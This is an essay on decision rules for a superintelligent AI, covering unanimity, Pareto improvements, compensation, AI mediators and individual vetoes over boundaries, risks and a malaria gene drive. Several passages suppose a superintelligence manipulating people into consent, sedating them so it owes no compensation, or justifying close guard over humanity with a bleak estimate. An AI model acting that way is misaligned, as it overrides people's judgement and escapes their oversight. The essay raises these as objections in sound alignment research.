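Buchanan and Tullock's claim that unanimity reduces external costs to zero covers harm that the group's own decisions cause, but not harm that the group fails to prevent. They discuss a factory whose smoke fouls the neighbours' air. If the smoke does more damage than it would cost to stop, they argue, the neighbours can agree to pay for cleaner equipment, and everyone gains. If no such deal is possible even when bargaining is free, they regard the external cost as only apparent. Rae rejects this analysis. Neighbours who can't afford to pay go on breathing the smoke, and under a unanimity rule the factory's owner can block any change with one vote.

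Rae treats inaction as a policy choice. A chimney either smokes or it doesn't, so if its owner and a neighbour disagree, one of them has to live with an outcome they refused. Not everyone, therefore, can have a right of consent over everything that affects them. A unanimity rule gives that right to whoever prefers the default. As Rae puts it, the rule entitles a person to keep a twenty-seventh fur coat rather than feed someone else's sick child.

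The political theorist James Fishkin makes a similar objection in *More Democracy*, a 1982 essay in the London Review of Books. He imagines a minority close to starvation whom a modest redistribution would save. Under unanimity, anyone who would lose slightly, or who disagrees, can block the redistribution. Fishkin calls this "tyranny-through-omission". He thinks avoidable starvation is tyrannical whether a majority or a single veto causes it.

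Tullock's *Comment on Rae's “The Limits of Consensual Decision”* (1975) cites research on redistribution that counts as a Pareto improvement, which is possible when richer people would rather give than see others go without. It also notes that most redistribution in modern welfare states is within the middle class, with relatively little moving from the wealthy to the poor. Majority rule therefore doesn't reliably feed the hungry either. But in Fishkin's case, a single person who doesn't care can block the food even if their neighbours are generous.

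The objection grows stronger as an AI becomes more capable. If a government has no cure for a disease, failing to agree on one causes no deaths. But roughly 170,000 people die every day, and if a superintelligence could prevent even a third of those deaths, each day an objector delayed it would lead to more than 50,000 preventable deaths.

### Whether any Pareto improvement exists

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that there are no Pareto improvements for billions of people. He is discussing a proposed fix to the random-draw bargaining scheme used in the latest version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). The fix would let people's representatives consider only Pareto improvements, and is meant to stop people who want to hurt others from gaining extra power. Cederborg objects that whatever a powerful AI does, even if it does nothing, someone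 will be worse off, so the representatives would have nothing to choose from.

Ordinary spite isn't enough to produce this result. One critic of Cederborg imagines nine heretics, one fanatic and twenty cakes. The fanatic gains 1 for each cake they receive and loses 1 for each cake a heretic receives. If every heretic gets one cake and the fanatic gets eleven, each heretic gains 1 and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2.

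Cederborg answers with the example of Bob, whom no gift can win over. Bob thinks that anything as powerful as the AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that an AI that neglects this duty is unethical. He would rather have no AI than let an unethical one decide the fate of the world. Dave is a heretic who strongly objects to being punished. If the AI punishes Dave, Dave is worse off than he would be without it, and if it doesn't, Bob is worse off, so none of the AI's options is a Pareto improvement.

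According to Cederborg, Bob's morality consists of common beliefs. Most people would blame an armed police officer who ignored a shooting, many think it wrong to get along with bad people, and many care who holds power as well as what they do with it.

The critic replies that Bob's extrapolated wishes would probably not include this demand. Heresy might mean nothing to someone who knew the truth about the universe, and people who disagree because they have had different experiences might agree if they all knew the same things. Bob also lives in a world where heretics already go unpunished, and he tolerates other trades that benefit them.

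Cederborg answers that Bob minds an unethical AI being in charge more than he minds the absence of punishment, and the present world has no such AI. Bob judges the AI directly, as most people judge a murderer, who remains one whatever he does afterwards, so his verdict doesn't rest on a chain of reasoning that new facts could break. Even if one Bob changed his mind, everyone like him would have to do the same. Cederborg thinks that extrapolation could change Bob only by rewriting his whole morality in ways that the present Bob would find horrific.

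The size of the population helps Cederborg's argument, which needs only one Bob and one Dave among 8.3 billion people. Even the critic put the chance that such people rule out every Pareto improvement at about 20%. But the argument requires the AI to count Bob as worse off when Dave goes unpunished, even though Bob's body, home and way of life stay the same. If the AI counted only effects on each person's own life, it would ignore Bob's objection, and some proposals might pass. The rule would then no longer be the Pareto condition, under which people judge for themselves what makes them worse off.

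### Choosing the default

Cederborg's claim that even doing nothing leaves someone worse off depends on the default. If the default is a world in which the AI exists but stays idle, doing nothing changes nothing, so nobody is worse off. If the default is a world without the AI, an idle AI may already leave Bob worse off, because it could punish heretics and doesn't.

The choice of default also changes the result in the ten-person example. Suppose a drought will leave each person 5 worse off unless the AI acts, and A, B and C would all prevent it. The table still gives the effects of these proposals relative to today. Suppose also that each member of M holds 1 unit of land that M's ancestors took from H's. A fair starting point would then put each member of M at −1, N at 0 and H at +6. A fails under all three defaults because N loses. The table shows the results for the other options.

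| Default | Doing nothing | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world as it is today | Everyone loses 5 | H loses 1 | Everyone gains |
| The world without the AI | No change | Everyone gains | Everyone gains |
| A fair starting point | Everyone loses | H loses 7 | H loses 5 |

If the default is today's world, only C passes, and the AI is not even allowed to stand by while the drought arrives. If the default is the world without the AI, B passes too, since H would rather have the noise than the drought. If the default is a fair starting point, nothing passes until H gets back the land or something of equal value. Under either of the other defaults, any member of M could veto the land's return.

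Wicksell thought voluntary agreement was fair only between people with roughly equal resources, so he wanted inheritance taxes high enough to amount to confiscation. Heirs could have vetoed those taxes under a strict unanimity rule, so wealth would have to be levelled before the rule took effect. Rae points out that Wicksell's scheme required unanimity to continue existing spending as well as to increase it. Applied strictly, it would let a single taxpayer end a pension that millions relied on.

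Nobody can observe what the world would be like without the AI. The AI would have to estimate it, and a bleak enough estimate would let it do almost anything. If it concluded that humanity would otherwise have died out, keeping everyone under close guard could count as a Pareto improvement, provided everyone would rather live that way than die.

A fair starting point avoids both problems, but people disagree about what is fair at least as much as they disagree about what the AI should do. They would have to settle on a default before they could use the unanimity rule, and they couldn't use the rule to choose one, because that decision would also need a default.

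The designers also have to decide whether the default changes over time. If C goes ahead and becomes the new default, H can block a later switch to B, which would take H from +1 to −1. The group would be stuck with C even if B's advantages grew a hundredfold, unless the others compensated H. If the default stays as it was on the day the AI started, the AI could later take away everything people had gained since, and nobody would count as worse off.

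## Whether abundance and better options could make everyone agree

In the ten-person example, the superintelligence chooses from a list of three proposals, and the unanimity rule leaves it with C, which does less good in total than B. A real superintelligence could write its own proposals, and it would probably make the world far richer. An optimist can argue that this removes the main objection to unanimity:

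- Growth makes compensation cheap, so the people who gain from a proposal can pay everyone who loses and still come out ahead.
- A superintelligence can search far more options than people can, including packages that no human negotiator would think of.
- So some option that everyone accepts will exist, and the superintelligence will find it.

Both premises are plausible, but the conclusion covers every person and every kind of loss, and some losses may have no price.

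### Compensation in the ten-person example

B fails under unanimity only because H loses 1, and a small payment from the nine people who gain would fix that. The six members of M could pay it alone. If each gives H 0.4, H ends up at +1.4, each member of M keeps 3.6, each member of N still has 4, and all ten people prefer B to C.

A is harder to pass, because in total M gains 60 from it and N loses 90. But suppose the AI becomes so productive that A is worth 100 to each member of M, while each member of N still loses 30. If each member of M pays 16, each member of N receives 32 and ends up at +2. Each member of M keeps 84, H stays at 0, and A passes.

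This works because M's gains grew and N's losses didn't. If N's losses had also grown tenfold, M could offer only 600 for a loss of 900, which still wouldn't be enough. So the first premise holds for losses that stay about the same size as the world gets richer, such as those from a noisy machine or a smaller garden.

### Drexler's thousandfold expansion

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued for the first premise on a global scale in his 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He uses "Paretotopian" for futures that people of almost every kind would strongly prefer to the present.

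Drexler starts with two parties who each hold half of a fixed stock of resources, so one can gain only if the other loses. If the stock grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of the new total, the other falls from 0.5 to 0.15. If the stock grows a thousandfold and is split the same way, the other party rises from 0.5 to 100. Drexler assumes that each doubling of wealth is worth about the same to its owner, so the table gives each party's gain in doublings of its starting holdings.

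| Growth of the stock | Each takes half | One takes 90% | The other gets 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | +0.6 | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| 1,000 times | +10.0 | +10.8 | +7.6 |

Taking 90% instead of half adds about 0.85 of a doubling in both rows, so on this scale growth doesn't reduce the temptation to be greedy. Drexler concedes the point in a note to his 2024 article of the same title and replies that people don't really think this way. Someone with $100,000 a year cares much more about getting $200,000 than about getting $200 million instead of $100 million.

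Drexler's other argument, about risk, works even without that reply. Suppose a party that tries to take 90% and fails ends up with only what it had at the start. The attempt is then a bad bet if its chance of failing is above 59% with 50% growth, or above 8% with thousandfold growth.

That risk comes from other people's resistance, and a party whose superintelligence obeyed nobody else might face very little of it. So abundance alone doesn't protect the weak. Abundance is more useful alongside a unanimity rule, which already forbids the grab, because it provides plenty to offer each person who would otherwise object.

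Drexler's goal is also less strict than unanimity, since a Paretotopian outcome is one where "(almost) everyone is better off, and (almost) no one is worse off". If "almost" leaves out one person in a million, 8,300 people could be worse off, and under a unanimity rule any of them could block it. Drexler also sets aside the upheaval that such rapid change would cause, which alone might make some people prefer the old world.

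### Trade between moral views

People also disagree about what would make the future good, and more wealth for everyone doesn't settle that. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill doubt that superintelligent advice would bring people's values together. People now agree on the importance of health and wealth partly because these help with nearly any aim. As people become able to pursue their exact ideals, those ideals diverge. A life perfected for pleasure might become uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which would look like a failure to someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what you want. A wider range of options can therefore bring more disagreement as well as more compromises.

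Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in trade. Suppose most people want a pleasant world much like ours, and a minority wants the universe to contain as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups can also trade if they care about different places or times, or accept different levels of risk. Sometimes one thing can serve two ideals, so people who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom might agree to create a society that is both blissful and wise. A superintelligence would help by making negotiation almost effortless and by enforcing contracts that nobody could break.

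Trade achieves less between people who all want the same thing without limit. Under a unanimity rule, they might still accept a division of empty galaxies, because nobody owns the galaxies today and any share is an improvement for someone who cares only about their own share. But countless divisions would leave everyone better off, and people would disagree about which to choose. If the AI proposes one and the only alternative is the default, the AI has chosen for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that threats could destroy much of the gains from trade.

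They argue that waiting for abundance could make a deal harder to reach. People who bargain before they are rich may settle for things that soon satisfy them, such as comfort and safety. Once they have those, they still want the things they can never have enough of.

### A geometric illustration

The optimist's second premise is that more options make agreement more likely. A theorem in geometry shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose the present is a point in a space with one dimension for each thing the AI could change independently, and each person has an arrow pointing in the direction they would most like to go. A small move pleases them if it goes even partly their way, meaning at an angle of less than 90° to their arrow. Some move pleases everyone if all the arrows lie within one half of the space.

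Wendel (1962), in *A Problem in Geometric Probability*, worked out how likely this is when the arrows point in random directions. For N people and d dimensions, the chance is

2^−(N−1) × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)],

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

The case of ten people and two dimensions shows where the formula comes from. Each person has a line through the starting point at right angles to their arrow, and only moves on the arrow's side of that line please them. The ten lines cut the plane into 20 wedges, and all the moves within a wedge please the same people. If each arrow could equally well have pointed the opposite way, there are 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely combinations of directions. Each wedge pleases all ten people in exactly one combination, and that combination is different for every wedge. So a move that pleases everyone exists in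 20 cases out of 1,024, or about 2%.

With more dimensions there are more regions. For ten people, the chance rises to 25% at d = 4, 50% at d = 5 and 91% at d = 7, and it reaches 100% at d = 10. A 50% chance always requires half as many dimensions as there are people. For 8.3 billion people, that means 4.15 billion dimensions. With 100,000 fewer dimensions, the chance falls to about 1.4%.

Having billions of dimensions is more plausible than it sounds. If the AI can improve each person's house, health or income separately, there are at least as many dimensions as people. Compensation works the same way, because paying H is a move in a direction that matters to H and costs the others little.

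This is only an illustration, because real wishes aren't random. Most people want less disease, which makes agreement easier, and some want their enemies to fail, which makes it harder. The theorem also leaves out the size of the gains. Most importantly, the result fails in any number of dimensions if two people's arrows point in exactly opposite directions, because every move that pleases one displeases the other. Random arrows almost never point in exactly opposite directions, and people who quarrel over one thing usually both care about something else, which leaves room for a deal. But Cederborg's Bob would accept no gift in return for leaving a heretic unpunished. If the heretic, Dave, would accept no gift in return for being punished, no amount of other goods would let the AI find a move that pleases both.

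### The time it takes to find an option

Even if there is an option that everyone would accept, people may have to wait for it. Economists study this with models of collective search, in which a group sees one proposal at a time and each member votes to accept it or wait for the next. Members lose by waiting because they value a later gain less than an immediate one.

*On the Optimal Majority Rule* (Compte and Jehiel, 2010) presents a model in which part of the gain from each proposal is the same for everyone and part varies randomly from person to person. In its example, the common part lies between −1 and 3 and the personal part between −1 and 1. In a very large group of patient people, majority rule gives each member an expected gain of about 3, the highest possible, while unanimity gives about 2. Both rules end up adopting a proposal whose common part is close to 3, but unanimity takes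 far longer. In a large group, someone always has a personal part near −1 and would get only about 2 from even the best proposal. That person votes yes only if waiting is worth no more than that, and long delays reduce the value of waiting to that level.

The result reverses if a proposer can divide the gains in any way. Suppose a group is sharing a pie that is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 3, and can reject it and wait for another. Under majority rule, a proposer has to satisfy only half the members, so a pie of size 1 is enough to win the vote, and the average pie that passes has size 2. Under unanimity, a proposer has to satisfy everyone, so the group holds out for a pie close to 3. A superintelligence that could attach payments to its proposals would be closer to this second model, which favours unanimity. The first model fits decisions whose effects nobody can divide or offset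 with payments.

Albrecht, Anderson and Vroman (2007) prove in *Search by Committee* that unanimity is the best rule if members are patient enough, even when they can't compensate one another. Compte and Jehiel explain that their own result differs because it applies to groups that are very large relative to their members' patience.

The patience needed for unanimous agreement grows quickly with the number of people. In *Bargaining over Randomly Generated Offers*, Compte and Jehiel (2004) consider random divisions of a fixed sum. If each round of waiting reduces the sum's value by one part in 10,000, four people who must all agree lose about 10% of it to delay. By the same formula, ten people lose nearly 40%. To keep their loss at 10%, the reduction per round would have to be about one part in ten billion, and ten times smaller again for each additional person.

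A superintelligence wouldn't propose divisions at random. In the same model, narrowing the range of proposals around an equal split to a tenth of its width also cuts the loss to a tenth. The AI could also present many options at once. Luxen and Rachidi (2021), in *Committee Search Design*, find that under unanimity, showing a committee several candidates together helps only if it reduces the effort of considering each one. Under any lower threshold above one half, it helps whenever searching takes little enough effort. Considering an option would take almost no effort for an AI that predicted votes, but not for one that had to ask 8.3 billion people about it.

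### Experiments with AI mediators

The best-known test of whether AI can find common ground used the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tried it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Small groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member wrote a short opinion. One language model then drafted several possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system used those predictions to run a simulated election, and the members ranked the leading statements themselves. They then wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system produced a revised version in the same way.

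Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups were less divided after mediated discussions but not after unmediated ones, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, and the revised ones gave minority views more weight than their share.

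These results show that an AI could find words that most members of a small group would endorse. Accepting a policy is much harder than endorsing a statement, because a policy can take away someone's land. The system also picks its statements by a vote, so it can choose one that a member disagrees with. Tessler and colleagues mention an earlier version that could instead judge each statement only by how the most dissatisfied member would rate it, which is closer to a unanimity rule.

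Later studies have had mixed results. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, had groups of three decide how to divide a donation between charities. In one study, 204 people worked with three leading models. In another, 675 people worked with different kinds of AI facilitator or with none. The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement in either study, but participants consistently preferred having one. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) compares a GPT-5 mediator with a human one and with none in disputes between a buyer and a seller, and its title suggests a more favourable result.

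Some people don't want an AI involved at all. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if an AI would facilitate it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. Attention is also limited. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back. The project therefore lets AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, so their agreement is only as reliable as their predictions of what people would accept.

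A more basic worry is that a system built to produce agreement can get it by changing people's minds instead of finding a better option. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the researcher Volpe's objection that Habermas never thought discussion should aim at consensus. Participants in the 2024 experiments did shift their views, perhaps for good reasons. But a superintelligence could be persuasive enough to win almost anyone's consent to almost anything, and a unanimity rule would then protect nobody.

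### What growth cannot supply

Some goods are valuable because of rank. A better house doesn't help someone who wants the best house in town if the neighbours' houses improve even more. Suppose the ten people judged C only by how their own gain compared with the average gain of 2.8. M and N would each be 0.2 above the average and H would be 1.8 below it, so H would veto C. Gains measured this way always add up to zero, so no proposal could be a Pareto improvement.

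Few people care only about rank. Suppose each person judges an option by their own gain minus a fraction w of the average gain. H then rejects C if w is above about 0.36. But if the ten share C's total gain of 28 equally, each gets 2.8 and all accept for any w below 1. So compensation still works when people care partly about rank, but it has to be more generous.

Drexler suggests that growth could end poverty without changing relative wealth, with billionaires building starships while the poorest people "only have orbital spacecraft". That would suit people who want to keep their rank, but not those who want to rise. Drexler accepts that people who want power over others are a harder case, because nobody can gain such power unless someone else loses freedom. An AI could ignore such wishes, as it could ignore nosy preferences, but people would then no longer be judging for themselves whether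 they were worse off.

Other things are sacred to people, meaning they won't sell them at any price and find an offer insulting. The US government took the Black Hills of South Dakota from the Sioux in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million in compensation. The Sioux have refused the money, which has since grown to more than $1 billion with interest, because they want the land back. If N's land held the graves of N's ancestors, M's offer of 32 each might fail in the same way, and an offer of 3,200 might offend N even more. Better options can still help in such cases, since the AI might find a way for M to get what it wants from A on other land.

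Abundance and better options can't make everyone agree when two groups want the same unique thing. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both think worship is very important but worship different deities. They agree that nobody can worship both at once, and each would find it easier to make a deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. In Jerusalem, Jews and Muslims revere the same hilltop. A superintelligence could build a perfect copy, but it would be worth little to people who care about the original because of what happened there.

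An AI following a unanimity rule could leave disputed matters, such as who controls a hilltop, as they are and look for agreement on everything else. It could propose a cure for a disease without proposing who should control the hilltop. This works if each group judges the cure on its own merits. If one group refuses the cure until it gets the hilltop, the dispute blocks the cure as well.

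## Individual vetoes over effects on oneself

Under a unanimity rule, anyone can object to anything, so people who want a hilltop can block a cure for a disease until they get it. The limited veto prevents this because it covers only self-regarding effects, those on a person's own body, mind, home or way of life. In Cederborg's example, Dave can veto being punished for heresy, but Bob, who wants him punished, can't veto a decision to leave him alone.

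Cederborg proposes a similar condition, under which each person must have real influence over which wishes about them the AI adopts. But the economist Amartya Sen proved that even such narrow veto rights can rule out a change that everyone prefers.

Under the limited veto, people don't need permission from billions of strangers to live as they like. But the veto works only if the AI can tell which effects count as effects on a particular person, and nearly everything a superintelligence does will affect everybody a little.

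### From Mill to Nozick

The idea of an individual veto goes back to Mill's harm principle. In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill held that adults should have "perfect freedom, legal and social" where their conduct affects nobody else's interests, or affects only people who are willing. Once conduct harms other people's interests, society may consider whether interfering would serve the general welfare. A person who breathes a factory's smoke has grounds for complaint but no veto, because society may decide that the factory is worth the smoke.

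In a later chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill also argues that people who fail a competitive examination or do badly in an overcrowded profession have no right to be spared the loss. They lose because others succeed, but he thinks humanity does better when people compete freely.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick pictures a line around each person that others may not cross without that person's consent. He then asks why others shouldn't be allowed to cross it without consent if they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the person no worse off than if nobody had crossed.

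One of his answers is that full compensation can leave one side with all the gains. In the richer version of proposal A, each member of M gains 100 and each member of N still loses 30. Compensating N fully costs M 90 in total and leaves N at 0, while M keeps the surplus of 510. If N could refuse, it could bargain for a share of that surplus.

Another answer is that compensation for an injury doesn't cover the fear of it. Someone who has broken an arm may think $2,000 makes up for it. But if a stranger says "I may break your arm in the next month" and promises $2,000 afterwards, you will spend the month afraid. Paying the victims also does nothing for people who were afraid but weren't injured.

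Nozick doesn't demand consent for everything either. Sometimes nobody can tell in advance who the victim will be, or asking them would be more trouble than the action is worth. In such cases he allows some boundary crossings without consent, provided the victims are compensated and the crossings don't cause fear, but he admits that he has no precise principle for deciding which to allow. He used this middle position to argue that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that the attempt fails at every step.

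### Boundaries as flows of information

Nozick's line is a moral one, so people who disagree about rights will draw it in different places. The AI researcher Andrew Critch wanted a line that an observer could find by measurement. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022), he divides the world into four parts for any living system:

- the interior, which he calls the viscera
- the active boundary, which the interior mostly controls and through which the system acts
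- the passive boundary, which the environment mostly controls and through which the system perceives
- the environment, which is everything else.

If the boundary is perfect, the environment affects the interior only through perceptions, and the interior affects the environment only through actions. Critch calls an inward leak infiltration. At each moment it equals

I(next interior and actions ; environment now | interior, actions and perceptions now).

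This is how many bits of information the environment gives about the system's next state and actions to someone who already knows the system's present state. Critch combines the amounts over time, for example by averaging them.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI aims a beam at H's brain, and the beam changes H's mood without H sensing anything. Knowing the result gives an observer one bit of information about H's next mood that H's present state doesn't, so infiltration is one bit. If the AI only tells H how the coin landed, the information enters through H's ears and infiltration is zero. Critch calls the matching measure for outward leaks exfiltration. An AI that learned H's wishes from a readout of H's brain, as Yudkowsky imagined, would cause a lot of exfiltration.

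Crossing a boundary doesn't always violate it. Critch's example is two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open up to exchange DNA. If Bailey opens up through its own decision-making process, Alex hasn't violated Bailey's boundary. Similarly, a surgeon who operates with the patient's consent hasn't violated the patient's boundary.

Critch's definition gives the limited veto a test that doesn't depend on what anyone prefers or believes about rights. Dave's freedom affects Bob only through the news he hears of it, so Bob has no veto. But an AI that always found the sentence that would persuade H would also score zero for infiltration, because it would act only through H's ears. Critch also wants the environment to leave a system able to keep making decisions, which would rule out wrecking H's judgement but perhaps not steering it.

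The definition also fits a cell, a fenced yard and a nation, so someone has to tell the AI which boundaries carry a veto. One commenter asked Critch when a baby acquires a boundary, and how to treat the boundary of a person who is slowly dying. The researcher Abram Demski objected in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* that an observer has to know where a person is before finding their boundary, though he later qualified this. His objection is more of a problem for the theory than for a superintelligence, which could recognise people at least as well as we do.

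### Light, breath and smoke

Measuring the physical effects on a person doesn't settle how large an effect must be before that person can veto it. The economist David Friedman, in *The Machinery of Freedom*, grants that someone who fires a thousand-megawatt laser at a neighbour's front door violates the neighbour's rights. But if the neighbour's control of the land is absolute, a flashlight beam violates them too, as does a lit match that the neighbour can see, or breathing out carbon dioxide that drifts over the fence. Any landowner within sight could forbid you to switch on a lamp, so owning land would be worth very little.

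The economist Murray Rothbard replied that an invasion must interfere with the owner's use or enjoyment of the property, not merely cross a boundary. *At Some Point It Would Be Nice If Rothbard's Critics Actually Read* (2015) defends this reply against the economist Gene Callahan, who complains that Rothbard forgot that value is subjective. If value is subjective, the owner judges what spoils their enjoyment. Friedman makes a similar point about counting only "significant" violations. If the owner decides what is significant, they can still forbid the lamp. If someone else decides, people are judging rights by their consequences, which absolute rights were meant to avoid.

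In a passage on Econlib (2014), the philosopher Michael Huemer finds it implausible that natural law alone determines how many photons you may send onto a neighbor's property. He thinks the limit depends partly on convention.

In *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985), the philosopher Peter Railton applies the argument to pollution. People who believe in natural property rights, in the tradition of John Locke, usually want the state to leave businesses alone. Railton argues that if they applied those rights strictly, they would have to forbid so much pollution that little of the freedom they value would remain. He adds that the same rights may permit too much, because they may not protect people from unwanted risks that never cause damage.

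### One chance in a billion

Friedman imagines Russian roulette with the revolver pointed at someone else. Most people agree that the target may knock the gun away if it has six chambers, but an absolute right to do so would also apply if it had a million. A private plane has some tiny chance of crashing through any roof within a thousand miles, so under the same right its pilot would need permission from everyone who lives in that area.

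Suppose a superintelligence could take an action that gives each of the 8.3 billion people on Earth a one-in-a-billion chance of death. On average, about eight people would die. If any risk to your body gives you a veto, everyone can veto the action, and the limited veto becomes the unanimity rule. If the risk is too small to count, the AI may cause those deaths without asking anyone.

A superintelligence would also act often. If it took a thousand actions a day that each put everyone at a one-in-a-billion risk of death, it would cause about 3 million expected deaths a year.

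A veto based only on each person's risk also ignores how the deaths are spread. An action with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone at once has the same eight expected deaths and puts each person at the same risk. The veto would treat the two actions alike, though only one of them could end humanity.

People accept many risks by choosing where to go. *Imposed Risk Controversies*, published by the Cato Institute, leaves out the dangers of using a road or of being an employee or customer, because agreements and understandings cover those. But a superintelligence's risks would reach people who stayed at home.

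### Effects that touch nobody's body

Some of the largest effects of a superintelligence would reach people indirectly. If it offered medical care for almost nothing, doctors would lose their incomes even though the AI had done nothing to them directly. Mill's view of competition gives them no veto. That makes sense when a few people lose to slightly better rivals, but the same view would also deny a veto to workers everywhere if they could no longer sell their labor.

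Heat and gases from the AI's factories would change the weather on every farm, by amounts too small to trace to any one factory. The AI's films and artificial companions might be so absorbing that children stopped speaking a language with a few thousand speakers. That would change their grandparents' way of life, but giving the grandparents a veto would let them decide what their grandchildren watch.

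The AI could also create a trillion digital people without changing any existing person's body or home. If the newcomers could vote, today's humans would hold less than 1% of the votes. If each newcomer had a veto instead, the AI would have about 120 times as many new people to ask as existing ones.

If all these effects count, almost everyone can block almost everything again, but if none of them do, an AI could take away most of what a person cares about while respecting their veto.

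### Ending malaria

Five repairs are meant to give the limited veto a workable scope, and one case can test them all. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa. Suppose the superintelligence designs a mosquito that can't carry the parasite. It adds a gene drive, which passes a genetic change to nearly all of an animal's offspring instead of the usual half, so the change spreads through the wild population. One release would end the disease within a few years. It would also give each person a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from some unforeseen effect, and the mosquitoes would bite people who object to engineered insects on religious grounds.

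Under a strict veto, any one person the release might affect can stop it. The 600,000 people who will die next year without it cannot veto the AI's inaction, because the rule covers only what the AI does.

One possible response to the difficulty is to have the AI protect boundaries instead of merely respecting them. According to *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis*, David Dalrymple (davidad) expects that this could stop people dying in pandemics but probably not of cancer, which takes place inside the person. *Boundaries for formalizing an MVP morality* describes his idea of an AI that minimises violations of its citizens' boundaries. Because malaria, like a pandemic, comes from outside the person, such an AI would probably release the mosquito whatever anyone said. It could also violate one person's boundary whenever that prevented two violations elsewhere, so nobody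 would really have a veto.

### A threshold of harm

One repair is to give people a veto only over risks of death above, say, one in a million. This would allow the release, as well as breathing and switching on lamps. But the designers would have to choose the threshold, and Nozick found it hard to imagine a principled way to do so, especially in the natural-rights tradition, which counts the theft of a penny as a violation of rights.

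Small risks also add up, and an AI could split a large risk into a thousand small ones. A cap on each person's total risk would prevent that. If the cap were one in 100,000 a year, the AI could take 10,000 actions as risky as the mosquito release each year, with up to 83,000 expected deaths. Someone would then have to decide which actions to allow under the cap. Nozick saw that such decisions seem to need a central authority. The obvious candidate is the AI itself, which would be making choices that the veto was meant to leave to people.

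Lercher (2007), in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, defends a right against negligent, reckless or intentional imposition of risk. Whether an act violates this right depends on fault, not on the size of the risk, so a carefully tested release might not violate it. But whether imposing a known risk is reckless depends largely on whether the benefits justify it, which the objectors dispute.

### A list of protected interests

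The designers could instead list the interests that carry a veto, such as life, health, home and privacy. *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* suggests that clean air and clean water would probably need separate entries, because they aren't obviously inside anyone's boundary.

The outcome of the malaria case then depends on how the list is worded. If the list protects health, the AI still has to know whether a one-in-a-billion risk counts as harm to health, so the list also needs a threshold. If it protects the natural environment, a single objector can block the release. If it protects neither, the release goes ahead, and people who believe that the insects desecrate their land have no say.

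Any list will also leave things out. People who wrote one before digital minds existed might not think to protect their share of influence in a world with a trillion such minds.

### Compensation in place of consent

A third approach lets the AI act without consent if it compensates people. The eight people who die can't benefit from a payment, so the AI would pay everyone in advance for the risk. If people value their lives at $10 million when they make choices about small risks, a one-in-a-billion chance of death is worth one cent. Paying everyone a cent would cost $83 million, or about $140 for each life saved in the first year. A superintelligence could easily handle these payments, though Nozick worried that paying everyone who bears a risk would be enormously expensive to administer.

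Compensation also helps when one person's refusal would be disastrous. Friedman imagines that an asteroid will kill everyone unless someone steals a piece of equipment worth $100, and he says he would steal it. If the rule allowed compensation in place of consent, an AI could take the equipment and pay for it.

This repair removes people's power to refuse. The religious objectors each get a cent, an amount the AI has calculated. Nozick allowed compensation without consent mainly where asking people was impossible or too expensive, but a superintelligence could ask almost everyone. He also wondered whether someone who imposes a risk could give people tranquillisers instead of compensating them for their fear. A superintelligence could calm people much more subtly and then claim that it owed them nothing.

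### Consent to general rules

People could also consent once to a rule instead of to each action. Nozick discusses the legal scholar Charles Fried's proposal that people would agree to let one another impose "normal" risks of death. Each person would accept a small risk from others' driving and flying in return for being free to drive and fly.

A Norwegian has almost nothing to gain from ending malaria in Africa, and might well veto a project to do so if it were considered on its own. But a rule might allow any project that saves at least a thousand lives for each expected death and exposes nobody to more than a one-in-a-billion risk of death. A thousand such projects would add at most one in a million to the Norwegian's risk. The Norwegian would be safer overall if even one of them, perhaps a cure for heart disease, cut that risk by more than the thousand projects added.

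Fried's trade is fair because drivers both impose risks and bear them. A superintelligence imposes risks without bearing them, so people's only return is the benefits of its projects, and they depend on the AI's estimates of both the risks and the benefits. Nozick adds that children who die from a pooled risk never get anything comparable in return. One refusal is enough to block a rule for pooling risks, as with Buchanan and Tullock's single unanimous choice of a voting rule, and the religious objectors have the same reason to refuse the rule as to refuse the mosquito.

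### Physical separation

The remaining repair is to keep an action's effects away from the people who refuse it. For example, the AI might design a mosquito gene drive that dies out after a few dozen generations, so that each region could accept or reject it. It could also give objectors an island that the modified mosquitoes never reach.

But people within a region can disagree. If one village refuses the mosquito, the villagers who wanted it don't get it, and their children go on dying of malaria. Letting every individual refuse would mean keeping the insects away from each objector, which would be possible only if the objectors were willing to live behind screens or move. A commenter on Critch's article makes a similar point about two people locked in a tiny closet, who can hardly have any personal space. Giving refusers whole worlds of their own would take far more room than Earth has.

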